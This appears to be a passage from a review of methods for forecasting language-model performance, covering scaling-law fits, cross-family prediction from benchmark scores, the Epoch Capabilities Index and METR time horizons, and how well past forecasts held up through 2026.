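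They fitted the curves to 1,000 problems set aside from the training data. Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, also rose steadily. But when the model learned from fewer problems at each step, its benchmark scores stalled while its success rate on the set-aside problems kept rising, so an accurate forecast of that success rate could be a poor guide to benchmark scores.

Later work found a similar limit on how far the curves can be extrapolated. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this sigmoid with a formula in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. Extrapolation was highly reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics and average scores, but less so for coding and planning. Doubling is a small increase in this field; Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning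 compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3.

### How many tasks follow a smooth curve?

The successes above could be unrepresentative if researchers mostly choose tasks where performance is easy to predict. Gadre and colleagues tested their models on 46 tasks but used only 17 for their main predictions. Lourie and colleagues used Gadre and colleagues' results to check for such selection, plotting performance on each task against loss and sorting the tasks by the shape of the curve.

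| Type of curve | What happens as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | Performance improves smoothly, following a simple formula |
| Inverse | Performance gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Performance improves over one range and gets worse over another |
| Noisy | Performance improves overall, but the points are widely scattered |
| Trendless | Performance has no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | Performance stays flat, then improves steeply |

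Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable, and the other 28 included well-known benchmarks.

The 39% figure probably understates what developers could predict. A task counted as predictable only if performance followed a straight line against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Breakthrough tasks failed this test because they follow a sigmoid, but Bhagia and colleagues used a sigmoid to predict several tasks well. Such a task is hard to predict only if all of the small models are on the flat part of the curve. Many of the 46 tasks were also too hard for models of this size, and scores near chance look noisy or trendless. Gadre and colleagues had chosen their 17 tasks partly to avoid this.

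But the shape of a curve can also depend on details that seem unimportant. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those from another set of models on ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, performance in Gadre and colleagues' experiments improved and then got worse, while the other models improved smoothly. The two teams had used different prompts and different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other models showed no trend because their losses were too close together to show one. Lourie and colleagues left out one more task because some of the software contained a wrong answer key.

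### Changing the text used to measure loss

Lourie and colleagues' most awkward finding for the two-step method is that a comparison between models can reverse when the researcher measures loss on different text. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of English web text, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models did better than the C4 models at the same loss on web text. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models did better.

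Nothing about the models had changed. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Model | Loss on web text | Loss on code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on web text only | 3.0 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Trained on web text and code | 3.0 | 1.5 | 45% |
| Trained on web text and code, but smaller | 3.4 | 2.0 | 30% |

Among models with a loss of 3.0 on web text, the one that was also trained on code scores higher. But among models with a loss of 2.0 on code, the one trained on code scores lower, because a model trained on code must be rather weak to have such a high loss on it.

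A developer avoids this problem by training the small models and the large one on the same text, since all of them then lie on one curve. The problem matters when the developer is trying to choose a training text, which is one of the main reasons to run small experiments.

Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, found that even changing the proportions of the same sources can affect scores. They trained two series of models on different mixtures, and at equal compute the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They suggest giving some tokens more weight than others when calculating loss, so that the loss reflects the abilities a task needs. Their predictions were typically off by about 3 points, but they set the weights using scores from dozens of models from other developers, so the method needs far more than one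 series of small models.

Even the loss can become unpredictable if the test text is too unlike the training text. Gadre and colleagues trained models on C4 and found that predictions of the models' loss on code often had large errors. Surprisingly, the same models' loss on German text followed the formula well.

### Why averages can still work

The average score across many tasks can be predictable even when most of the individual tasks are not, because a task with no trend adds little to the change in the average. Suppose that a larger model gains 20 points on each of 18 tasks out of 46, while its scores on the other 28 change only by independent random amounts of about 5 points each. The 18 gains raise the average by 7.8 points, and the random changes typically move it by only 0.6.

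Inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on a task, doesn't prevent us from predicting the average score either, unless many such tasks change direction together. If scores on those tasks fall at a steady rate, the average just rises more slowly.

Gadre and colleagues' success in predicting averages is therefore compatible with Lourie and colleagues' result. Neither result helps a developer worried about one dangerous ability, because that ability might be among the irregular ones.

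### Letting a neural network make the forecast

If no single formula fits every task, a forecaster could learn the shapes of performance curves from data. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the records of 144 published training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network receives a model's scores from the first 20% of its training run and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. It predicts the model's scores over the remaining 80%.

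Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, 44% lower than the usual sigmoid's 3.56, even though Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoid the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. The network also did better on model families that weren't in its training data, including a model with a different kind of architecture.

But the network had an advantage too, because it was given the model's scores so far, while the sigmoid had only the loss. Hu and colleagues also trained a version of the network on the earlier scores alone. Averaged over the ten main benchmarks for which they give separate results, the errors were 3.6 points for the sigmoid, 2.1 for the scores-only network, and 1.8 for the full network. About four-fifths of the improvement was available without any information about loss. Their main comparison doesn't include a forecast that the score will stay at its latest value,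 which would show how much of the improvement comes simply from having that value.

The network gives useful estimates of its own uncertainty. Its 80% intervals contained the true score 77.6% of the time. It was less reliable at predicting which of two competing models would finish with the higher score. It was right in 76.6% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

Like the work on reinforcement learning, this is mostly evidence about predicting the rest of a run that has already started. A developer could use this kind of prediction to stop a disappointing run early, but couldn't use it to decide whether to start a large run, because there would be no scores from that run yet.

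### How small can the small models be?

Forecasting from tiny models would take the least compute, but earlier researchers had found that scaling laws fitted to models with under 100 million parameters were unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings a developer picks before training, such as how large a correction the model makes at each step.

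They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried many random combinations of settings at each size. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law was clear but gave poor predictions. With 256, the fitted law accurately predicted the loss of models with up to 268 million parameters, about eight times as large as the largest model used to fit it.

Small models need this much care because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within a small margin of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. The small models tend to look worse than they should, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

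Tuning didn't make long extrapolations reliable. Curves fitted to separate random samples of the paper's own runs agreed near the data but spread apart further out. Far beyond the data, the predicted loss is mostly the floor, E. Small models' losses are far above that floor, so they provide little information about its value.

This can change which model design looks better. Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared two versions of the standard language-model design, which differ in where the network rescales its internal numbers. The version that rescales before each main operation did better in the range they tested. The other version appeared to overtake it at larger sizes when they allowed each its own floor, but not when they assumed a shared one. They preferred the first version because it was easier to tune and because the fitted curves are more reliable near the data.

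Their method predicts loss, and they rely on evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if trained on the same text. That no longer holds if a developer changes the text, and they say that small experiments then have limited ability to predict how a large model will turn out. A developer who finds better training text halfway through planning can't simply reuse the old forecast, and may have to train a new series of small models.

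## Comparisons across published models

Most people who want to forecast AI progress can't train a series of models, but they can look up the scores of many published models. Developers usually release a model family, a set of models built in the same way, in only three to five sizes, which is too few to determine an S-shaped curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that predicting from compute within one family typically takes at least five models. Even then, each of the two families they tested gave an accurate prediction on one task and a poor one on another.

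Pooling the families gives far more data, but a given amount of compute no longer implies a given level of ability. These are some of the MMLU scores that Ruan and colleagues collected, on a test where guessing gives 25%:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 58% |
| OPT-66B | 7.1 × 10^22 | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 44% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.5 × 10^23 | 66% |
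| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10^23 | 31% |

BLOOM used 17 times as much compute as Phi-2 and scored little better than guessing. It had 176 billion parameters but was trained on only 366 billion tokens of text, far fewer than the optimal number for a model that size under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Phi-2 was trained partly on text generated by other models, and its compute figure leaves out the compute used to generate that text. No single curve of score against compute could pass near all five points.

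According to Ruan and colleagues, Owen (2024) used linear and sigmoid curves to extrapolate benchmark scores from compute, pooling public models from different families despite their differences in efficiency. Such curves also have to leave out the models people most want to forecast, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, because their developers didn't publish the training compute.

### From a table of scores to a curve

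Ruan and colleagues' solution assumes that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Two models with the same abilities should then get the same score on a new task, even if they were trained with different amounts of compute. A forecaster can therefore measure ability from benchmark scores and ignore compute.

They started with the scores of 77 pretrained-only models from 21 families on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. They separately analysed instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, bringing the total to about 100 models.

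They then used principal component analysis to reduce each model's eight scores to three numbers. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasized mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflected programming.

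Within each family, the components rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

component = θ·log(C) + ν

The slope θ and the intercept ν differ between families. The line for the first component fitted well in every family, with an R² above 0.9.

Finally, they fitted a sigmoid from the components to the score on each new task:

logit(score) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three components. The weights differ between tasks but are the same for every family, so models from all the families can be used to fit them.

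To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues converted each model's ability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. With this equivalent compute, C, in units of 10^21 operations, their formula for answering questions in Persian is

logit(score) = 2.32·log₁₀(C) − 8.43

They also fitted formulas for GSM8K, the set of math word problems, with and without asking the model to write out its reasoning. The formulas give these scores:

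| Equivalent compute | Questions in Persian | Word problems, answered directly | Word problems, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10^22 (Llama 2 7B) | 2% | 6% | 17% |
| 8.4 × 10^23 (Llama 2 70B) | 16% | 17% | 61% |
| 8.4 × 10^24 | 66% | 38% | 92% |

Someone who tested only models like those in the first row might conclude that they can't answer questions in Persian and that writing out the reasoning helps only a little. Wei and colleagues had reported that written reasoning helped with word problems only above about 10^23 operations. In these formulas, the benefit grows steadily from zero at about 6 × 10^21 operations, with no threshold.

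### How much one number explains

The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in the scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues cite two similar results. Ilić found that one factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards, and Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to explain 82% on HELM, another large collection of benchmarks. General measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index rely on this pattern.

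But explaining 80% of the variance cuts the typical error by only about 55%, because variance is measured in squared points. The typical error is the spread of the scores multiplied by the square root of the unexplained share. If scores on a benchmark typically lie 20 points from their average, a component that explains 80% of their variance leaves a typical error of about 9 points, and three components that explain 97% leave about 3.5 points.

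The share that one component explains also depends on which models are in the table. The models ranged from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, and almost any benchmark can distinguish the largest from the smallest. The leading models of a single year are much closer together in general ability, so one component would probably explain less of the difference between them.

A component that explains little of the overall variance can still strongly affect the predicted score on a particular task. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the third component has a weight of about 40, compared with 6 for the first. When the formula is rewritten in terms of the original benchmarks, the largest weight is on XWinograd, which tests in several languages whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. An extra two points on XWinograd would raise the predicted subtraction score from 50% to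 about 66%. Understanding pronouns presumably doesn't help a model subtract, so the weight probably reflects some other difference between the models in the sample. The formula could therefore be unreliable for a new model family in which the two skills aren't correlated.

### Tests on stronger models

To test their method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the other 30. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of the usual value because too many of the smaller models already had nearly perfect scores.

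The components predicted the held-out scores accurately on all four tasks, while predictions from training compute were much worse. On another of Wei and colleagues' tasks, writing words in the phonetic alphabet, the predictions captured the general rise but didn't follow the results closely.

This is good evidence that some apparent jumps are steep sigmoids. A steep sigmoid can look like a sudden jump when only five models are spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, but with dozens of models, some land on the steep part of the curve.

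The test was easier than it looks, though, because a limit on compute doesn't cleanly separate weak models from strong ones. The group used for fitting included Phi-2, which scored 58% on MMLU, while the group to be predicted included BLOOM, which scored 31%. Some of the predictions were therefore for models weaker than ones used to fit the curve. Ruan and colleagues addressed this by also splitting the models by their score on the task itself. In seven of eight combinations of task and splitting rule, predictions from the three components had much lower errors than predictions from compute.

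Ruan and colleagues also predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a model to take many actions in a row. They held out the top tenth of the models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate, even though every model used for fitting had scored much lower. Scores on HumanEval, the programming benchmark, had a large weight in the formulas for both benchmarks. The accuracy of these predictions is encouraging for forecasting agents, but they covered only two kinds of model. When they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the predictions followed the trend but were somewhat too low.

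The formulas in "Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" were published in May 2024 and checked that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas for the emergent tasks still worked well. The one for word problems answered directly was a bit off, but more accurate than a formula based on compute.

That was a fair test of whether the formulas apply to new models, but it didn't forecast what new models would be able to do. To predict a model's score in Persian, someone first has to run it on MMLU, HumanEval and the other benchmarks, so the model must already exist. Ruan and colleagues added a clarification about this to the paper two months after its release. The method is useful for estimating the result of a test that is hard to run from tests that are easier to run. Predicting the score of a model that nobody has built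 also requires a forecast of its components. A developer could get that forecast from its own family's compute line, but outsiders can't do this for a family whose efficiency they don't know.

Compute was a better predictor when the target was an average score. Ruan and colleagues averaged the scores on all the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and found that training compute alone gave reasonable predictions. They suggest that averaging removed some of the noise, as we would expect from the argument for general measures.

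### Filling gaps and going beyond the data

How predictable scores seem depends heavily on which results a researcher hides. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected 56,143 results from BIG-Bench, covering 51 models from six families on 313 tasks. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Then they hid results in several ways:

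| Results hidden from the network | R² | Typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 0.95 | 5 points |
| Everything for randomly chosen pairs of family and task | 0.89 | 7 points |
| Everything for some families on a whole group of tasks | 0.86 | 8 points |
| Everything for the largest GPT-3 | 0.70 | 13 points |
| Everything for the largest PaLM | 0.15 | 27 points |

The random selection mostly tests whether the network can fill gaps between related results. If the hidden result is a model's score with two worked examples, the training data probably includes the same model's scores on the same task with one and three examples. A high R² is also easier to get when some tasks are much harder than others. A baseline that only adds an average effect for each model to an average effect for each task got an R² of 0.71 on the same split.

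The last two rows are closer to forecasting, because the hidden model is larger than any other in its family. For PaLM, the network did only slightly better than guessing the average score for every task. GPT-3 was probably easier because larger models from other families, including PaLM, were still in the data. When the largest PaLM was hidden, no model of similar size remained, and only two smaller PaLMs were left in the data.

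When Ye and colleagues let the network train on a tenth of the largest PaLM's results, its R² on the rest rose from 0.15 to 0.68. Like Ruan and colleagues' method, this approach requires a model that already exists and has been tested on some tasks.

These experiments also help explain why people disagree about emergent abilities. On the random split, the network predicted emergent tasks almost as well as the others, with an R² of 0.94 compared with 0.95. One emergent task, a kind of modified arithmetic on which scores jump, was among the five most predictable. Ye and colleagues think the network could predict the jump because its training data included the same jump in similar models, or with a different number of worked examples. But when they hid all of a model family's results on a task, the network sometimes predicted jumps that didn't happen.

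Ye and colleagues gave their network only each model's family and number of parameters, not the amount or quality of its training text. Better information might have improved the predictions for PaLM. Still, an R² of 0.95 for filling gaps is very weak evidence of how well anyone can predict the next large model's performance.

### Six routes to a score

Pimpale and colleagues ran their back-test on 38 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. They used an expanding window, fitting a method to the earliest releases and predicting the next group, then adding that group to the data and predicting the one after it. They never fitted the method to a model released later than the ones being predicted, so the test is much closer to real forecasting.

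They compared six ways to predict a benchmark score. Each starts from training compute or release date and predicts the score either directly or through an intermediate measure of ability. That measure is the first component of the model's benchmark scores or its Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. To produce Elo ratings for language models, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and the winner gains points from the loser.

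The two-step routes supply what Ruan and colleagues' formulas lack, a way to estimate the ability of a model that doesn't exist yet.

For the leading models, predicting the score from release date via the first component was most accurate, with an RMSE of 0.082. Predicting it from compute via Elo was least accurate, with an RMSE of 0.197, or about 20 points. Direct predictions had an RMSE of 0.119 from compute and 0.125 from release date.

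Date predicted better than compute only in the two-step routes. Compute did slightly better in the direct routes, but with 38 models the difference is too small to mean much.

Date should predict performance better than compute does, because it also reflects improvements in training methods and data. If better methods double the effect of each operation every year, a model trained three years after another with the same compute will perform as if it had used eight times as much. A forecast based only on compute would give both models the same score.

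Release date has the opposite weakness. A company can release a tiny model and its best model on the same day, and a forecast based only on date would give both the same score. This matters little when forecasting the best score at a given time, but it would make date a poor predictor of an arbitrary new model's score.

It's harder to say why predictions from compute did so badly when they went through Elo. Voters may reward qualities such as tone and formatting, which depend more on post-training than on the scale of pretraining. Predicting Elo from compute would then add an error that predicting benchmark scores directly from compute avoids.

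### The forecasts for early 2026

To forecast agent performance, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, although the first component had given the smallest error in the back-test. Elo has the advantage of covering closed models, which don't appear on the Open LLM Leaderboard but often lead on agent benchmarks.

They made separate forecasts for models in a simple harness and for the best systems, whose developers put much more work into the harness. For January 2026 they predicted:

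| Benchmark | Simple harness | Best systems |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (professional hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% |

On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they predicted a score of 0.73, where 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. They warned that all these forecasts might be too low because the method didn't account for recent gains from letting models use more compute while answering.

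On SWE-Bench Verified, the forecast for the best systems turned out too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 80.9%, so the forecast missed by about 6 points. (A survey of human forecasters had a median of 88%, a slightly larger miss in the same direction.)

Whether a 6-point error is good depends on the naive baseline. The best public result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 62.2%, and a forecast of no change from there would have missed by about 19 points. But OpenAI had announced 71.7% for o3 before Pimpale and colleagues published, and a forecast of no change from that figure would have missed by only about 9 points. The curve did better than both baselines, but beat the second by only about 3 points.

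Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 0.73 for RE-Bench was far too low. Epoch AI reports a score of 1.13 at the end of 2025, up from about 0.61 when the survey's forecasters made their predictions, so the forecast captured less than a quarter of the gain. It put the best systems well short of the expert solution, which they in fact passed. The median human forecaster predicted 1.1, which was almost exactly right.

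Cybench scores also rose faster in 2025 than human forecasters collectively expected, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That alone doesn't show whether the best score passed 66%.

The two forecasts missed in opposite directions even though they used the same trend in Elo. An error in that trend alone would have made both forecasts too high or both too low. So there must have been an error specific to at least one benchmark, which a perfect forecast of general ability would not have fixed. Either the curve from Elo to the score was wrong, or the later results came from a different harness than the earlier ones.

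Differences in harness also make the 54% forecast hard to check. The published 80.9% comes from a system built to get a high score, so it doesn't show how a leading model would have done in Pimpale and colleagues' simple harness. Finding out would require running the models of early 2026 in that harness. The difference could be large, because moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the simple harness to the best one added more points than the best systems gained over the following year.

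## Trends over time in general measures

Forecasts for a single benchmark can fail because of something peculiar to that benchmark, such as its harness. A general measure averages out much of this error, so if trends over time can predict anything about AI, they should predict general measures. The two general measures with a long enough record to check are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the time horizon by comparing AI models' success at tasks with the time people need for them.

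### One scale for models and benchmarks

A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues connect them through the models and benchmarks in between. They use the usual S-shaped curve:

score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

The fitting procedure estimates each model's capability C and each benchmark's difficulty D and slope a by finding the values that together best fit all the known scores.

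In an invented example where every slope is 1, an old model scores 95% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a harder one. In logits, those scores are about 3 and −2, so the second benchmark is 5 units harder than the first. A newer model scores 73% on the harder benchmark, or about 1 logit, so it is 3 units more capable than the old model. It would score nearly 100% on the easy benchmark, so running that test is unnecessary. The newer model's score on a third, still harder benchmark would extend the scale further.

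Adding 10 to every C and every D changes no prediction, because only the differences between them matter. Doubling every C and D and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

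The ECI uses the same method with different units. It puts the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of Ho and colleagues' units equals about 24 ECI points. Epoch AI now calculates the index from 59 benchmarks and reports it for 264 models.

The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so if it shows capability rising steadily over time, the method didn't force that result.

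The method leaves out differences between models with the same overall capability. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions had an average R² of 0.81. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A coding score forecast from the ECI would therefore have some error even if the ECI forecast were perfect.

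### How well past trends held

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress, so a delay at one company should have little effect on the best score.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the trend came from better training methods. With training compute held fixed, capability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. By their central estimates, fivefold annual growth in compute accounts for the other 0.27. Compute might grow only 3.6-fold a year once training runs stop getting longer. If methods kept improving at the same rate, the whole trend would then slow by about a tenth, which a forecaster could easily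 miss for a year.

But progress in some years has been far from the average rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-3.5, from March 2022, a score of 118.6 and GPT-4, from a year later, 125.8. A forecast of another 7 points over the following year would have been far too high, because the record at the end of February 2024 was 126.6, held by Claude 3 Opus. A forecast of no change would have missed by less than a point. The 7-point gain was a poor estimate of the trend, because GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain (its interval runs from 104 to 122). Still, the record barely rose for nearly a year after GPT-4.

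To test their method, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models up to September 2024 and extended it for a year. They deliberately chose the worst moment for a forecast, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month. Every model that set a record afterwards was a reasoning model, and the line slightly underestimated these models' performance.

The word "slightly" may understate the error. Up to April 2024, capability had been rising by 0.352 units a year. At that rate, a forecaster who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 would have predicted about 2.2 for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2.65. The forecast would have captured a little under half of the gain. The line that Ho and colleagues extended presumably did better because it included a few of the months of faster progress. Either way, extending the trend was much better than predicting no change,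 but it missed a large part of the gain.

### The change of pace in 2024

To test whether progress had sped up, Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend, without fixing the date of the bend in advance. The best fit put it in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 after, so progress became 1.95 times as fast, just under the factor of two they had required to call a change an acceleration.

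This test often gives false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on artificial data in which progress never sped up, it indicated an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. Suppose progress has a 10% chance of doubling in speed in a given year, and the test always detects a doubling. With a 38% false-alarm rate, only about 23% of alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to decide what to investigate further.

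Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence for the change in 2024. It compares eight curves, ranging from a constant rate of progress to one that becomes infinite on a particular date. For each measure, the researchers fitted every curve to early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, added the next result and repeated this. They used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

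On the first three measures taken together, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. One possible reason is that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts at each problem and no external tools. The test could also have missed a real change, because there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

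The three measures that sped up are partly based on the same data. The ECI's 59 benchmarks include METR's time horizons and several of the tests in the mathematics index. All three also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. So the evidence for an acceleration is strong in those subjects and much weaker in others.

Ho and colleagues' break comes five months before the first reasoning model, which may be because they fitted a bent line, and a bent line can't jump. In Epoch AI's latest data, the line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the line for other models in September 2024. The two lines meet around February 2024 if they are extended backwards. If a researcher fits a single bent line to a series that jumps in September, the bend will tend to appear several months too early.

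Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two straight lines, so the researchers couldn't settle on one growth rate. This hardly matters for a short forecast, but it matters a lot for a long one. Suppose an index gained 14 points last year. If it keeps gaining 14 points a year, it will rise by 70 points in five years, but if each year's gain is 20% larger than the last, it will rise by 125. Over the next six months, the two forecasts differ by about one point.

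People also disagree about whether the faster pace will last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that progress will slow down again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute. The argument is plausible because a company can quickly multiply a small compute budget by ten, but not a large one. The ECI had shown no sign of this slowdown by September 2026.

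### The index since December 2025

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which uses data up to December 2025, puts the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, a dashboard from December 2025, gives 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 150. At 15 points a year, the best model should have reached about 166 by 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's page on that model lists its score as 167. At the older rate of 8 points a year, the forecast would have been 159.

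Only part of this is a true test. By December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 154, so 4 of the 16 points were in the data used to estimate the rate. The other 12 points came later, over about nine months. The trend also did well for the other models that set records in this period:

| Model | Release | 150 plus 15 points a year | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 157.5 | 156.2 |
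| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 160.6 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.6 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166.1 | 167 |

The average error is about 0.7 points. A forecast of no change from the record at the end of 2025, about 155, would have missed by 6 points on average.

Some of this accuracy must be luck, because the misses are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results and refits the model. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in the December data to 153.1 in the September 2026 data.

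The table also includes only models that set a record, which makes the trend look more accurate than it was. No model set a record between early June and early September. In mid-August, the trend implied a score of about 165, but the best available model was still at 162.5, so a forecast based on the trend would have been almost 3 points too high.

Epoch AI has since fitted a new line to the record-setting reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year. It gives a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8, which contains GPT-6 Astra's score. It gives 168.8 for 3 December 2026, with an interval of 165.2 to 175.0.

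That December forecast is an easier test than its interval suggests. It applies to the next model that sets a record, which now requires a score above 167. If a model sets a record on that date, its score can't fall below the interval, so the forecast will be wrong only if the score is above 175.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is easier to interpret because its unit is time. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering and research, and measures or estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each one. A model usually attempts each task eight times. METR then fits this curve to the results:

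probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person about 70 minutes, 60% of 6-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. METR (2026) warns that a time horizon measures how long the work takes a human, not how long an AI system can work on its own.

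METR's original paper, from 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on when the trend starts, and somewhat on the tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
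| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changed partly because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, changing the tasks made progress look faster. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. For the period since 2023, the newer figure of 131 days is only just inside the older one's margin of error (129 to 211 days), and the two figures would lead to quite different forecasts.

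Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out just under a year later, and METR measured its horizon at about 12 hours. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the different doubling times would have given these forecasts:

| Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| 131 days | 6.2 hours |
| 89 days | 15 hours |

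The seven-month trend was too low by a factor of almost four. The 89-day trend was too high by only about a quarter, but METR published it one week before Opus 4.6 came out and had fitted it to models released up to November 2025, so the data already covered most of the year.

The results that were still unknown cover a much shorter period, the ten weeks between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of about 4.9 hours in METR's current data. If the horizon had doubled every 89 days, it would have reached about 9 hours by the time of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's measured horizon was longer, so the faster trend was too low over this period.

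A forecaster could have done fairly well in early 2025, though. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, with time horizons doubling every three to five months. Extrapolating that rate would have predicted a time horizon of about 5 to 14 hours for February 2026, and the measured value was 12 hours. But the estimate was based on only six data points, and most people quoted the seven-month doubling time.

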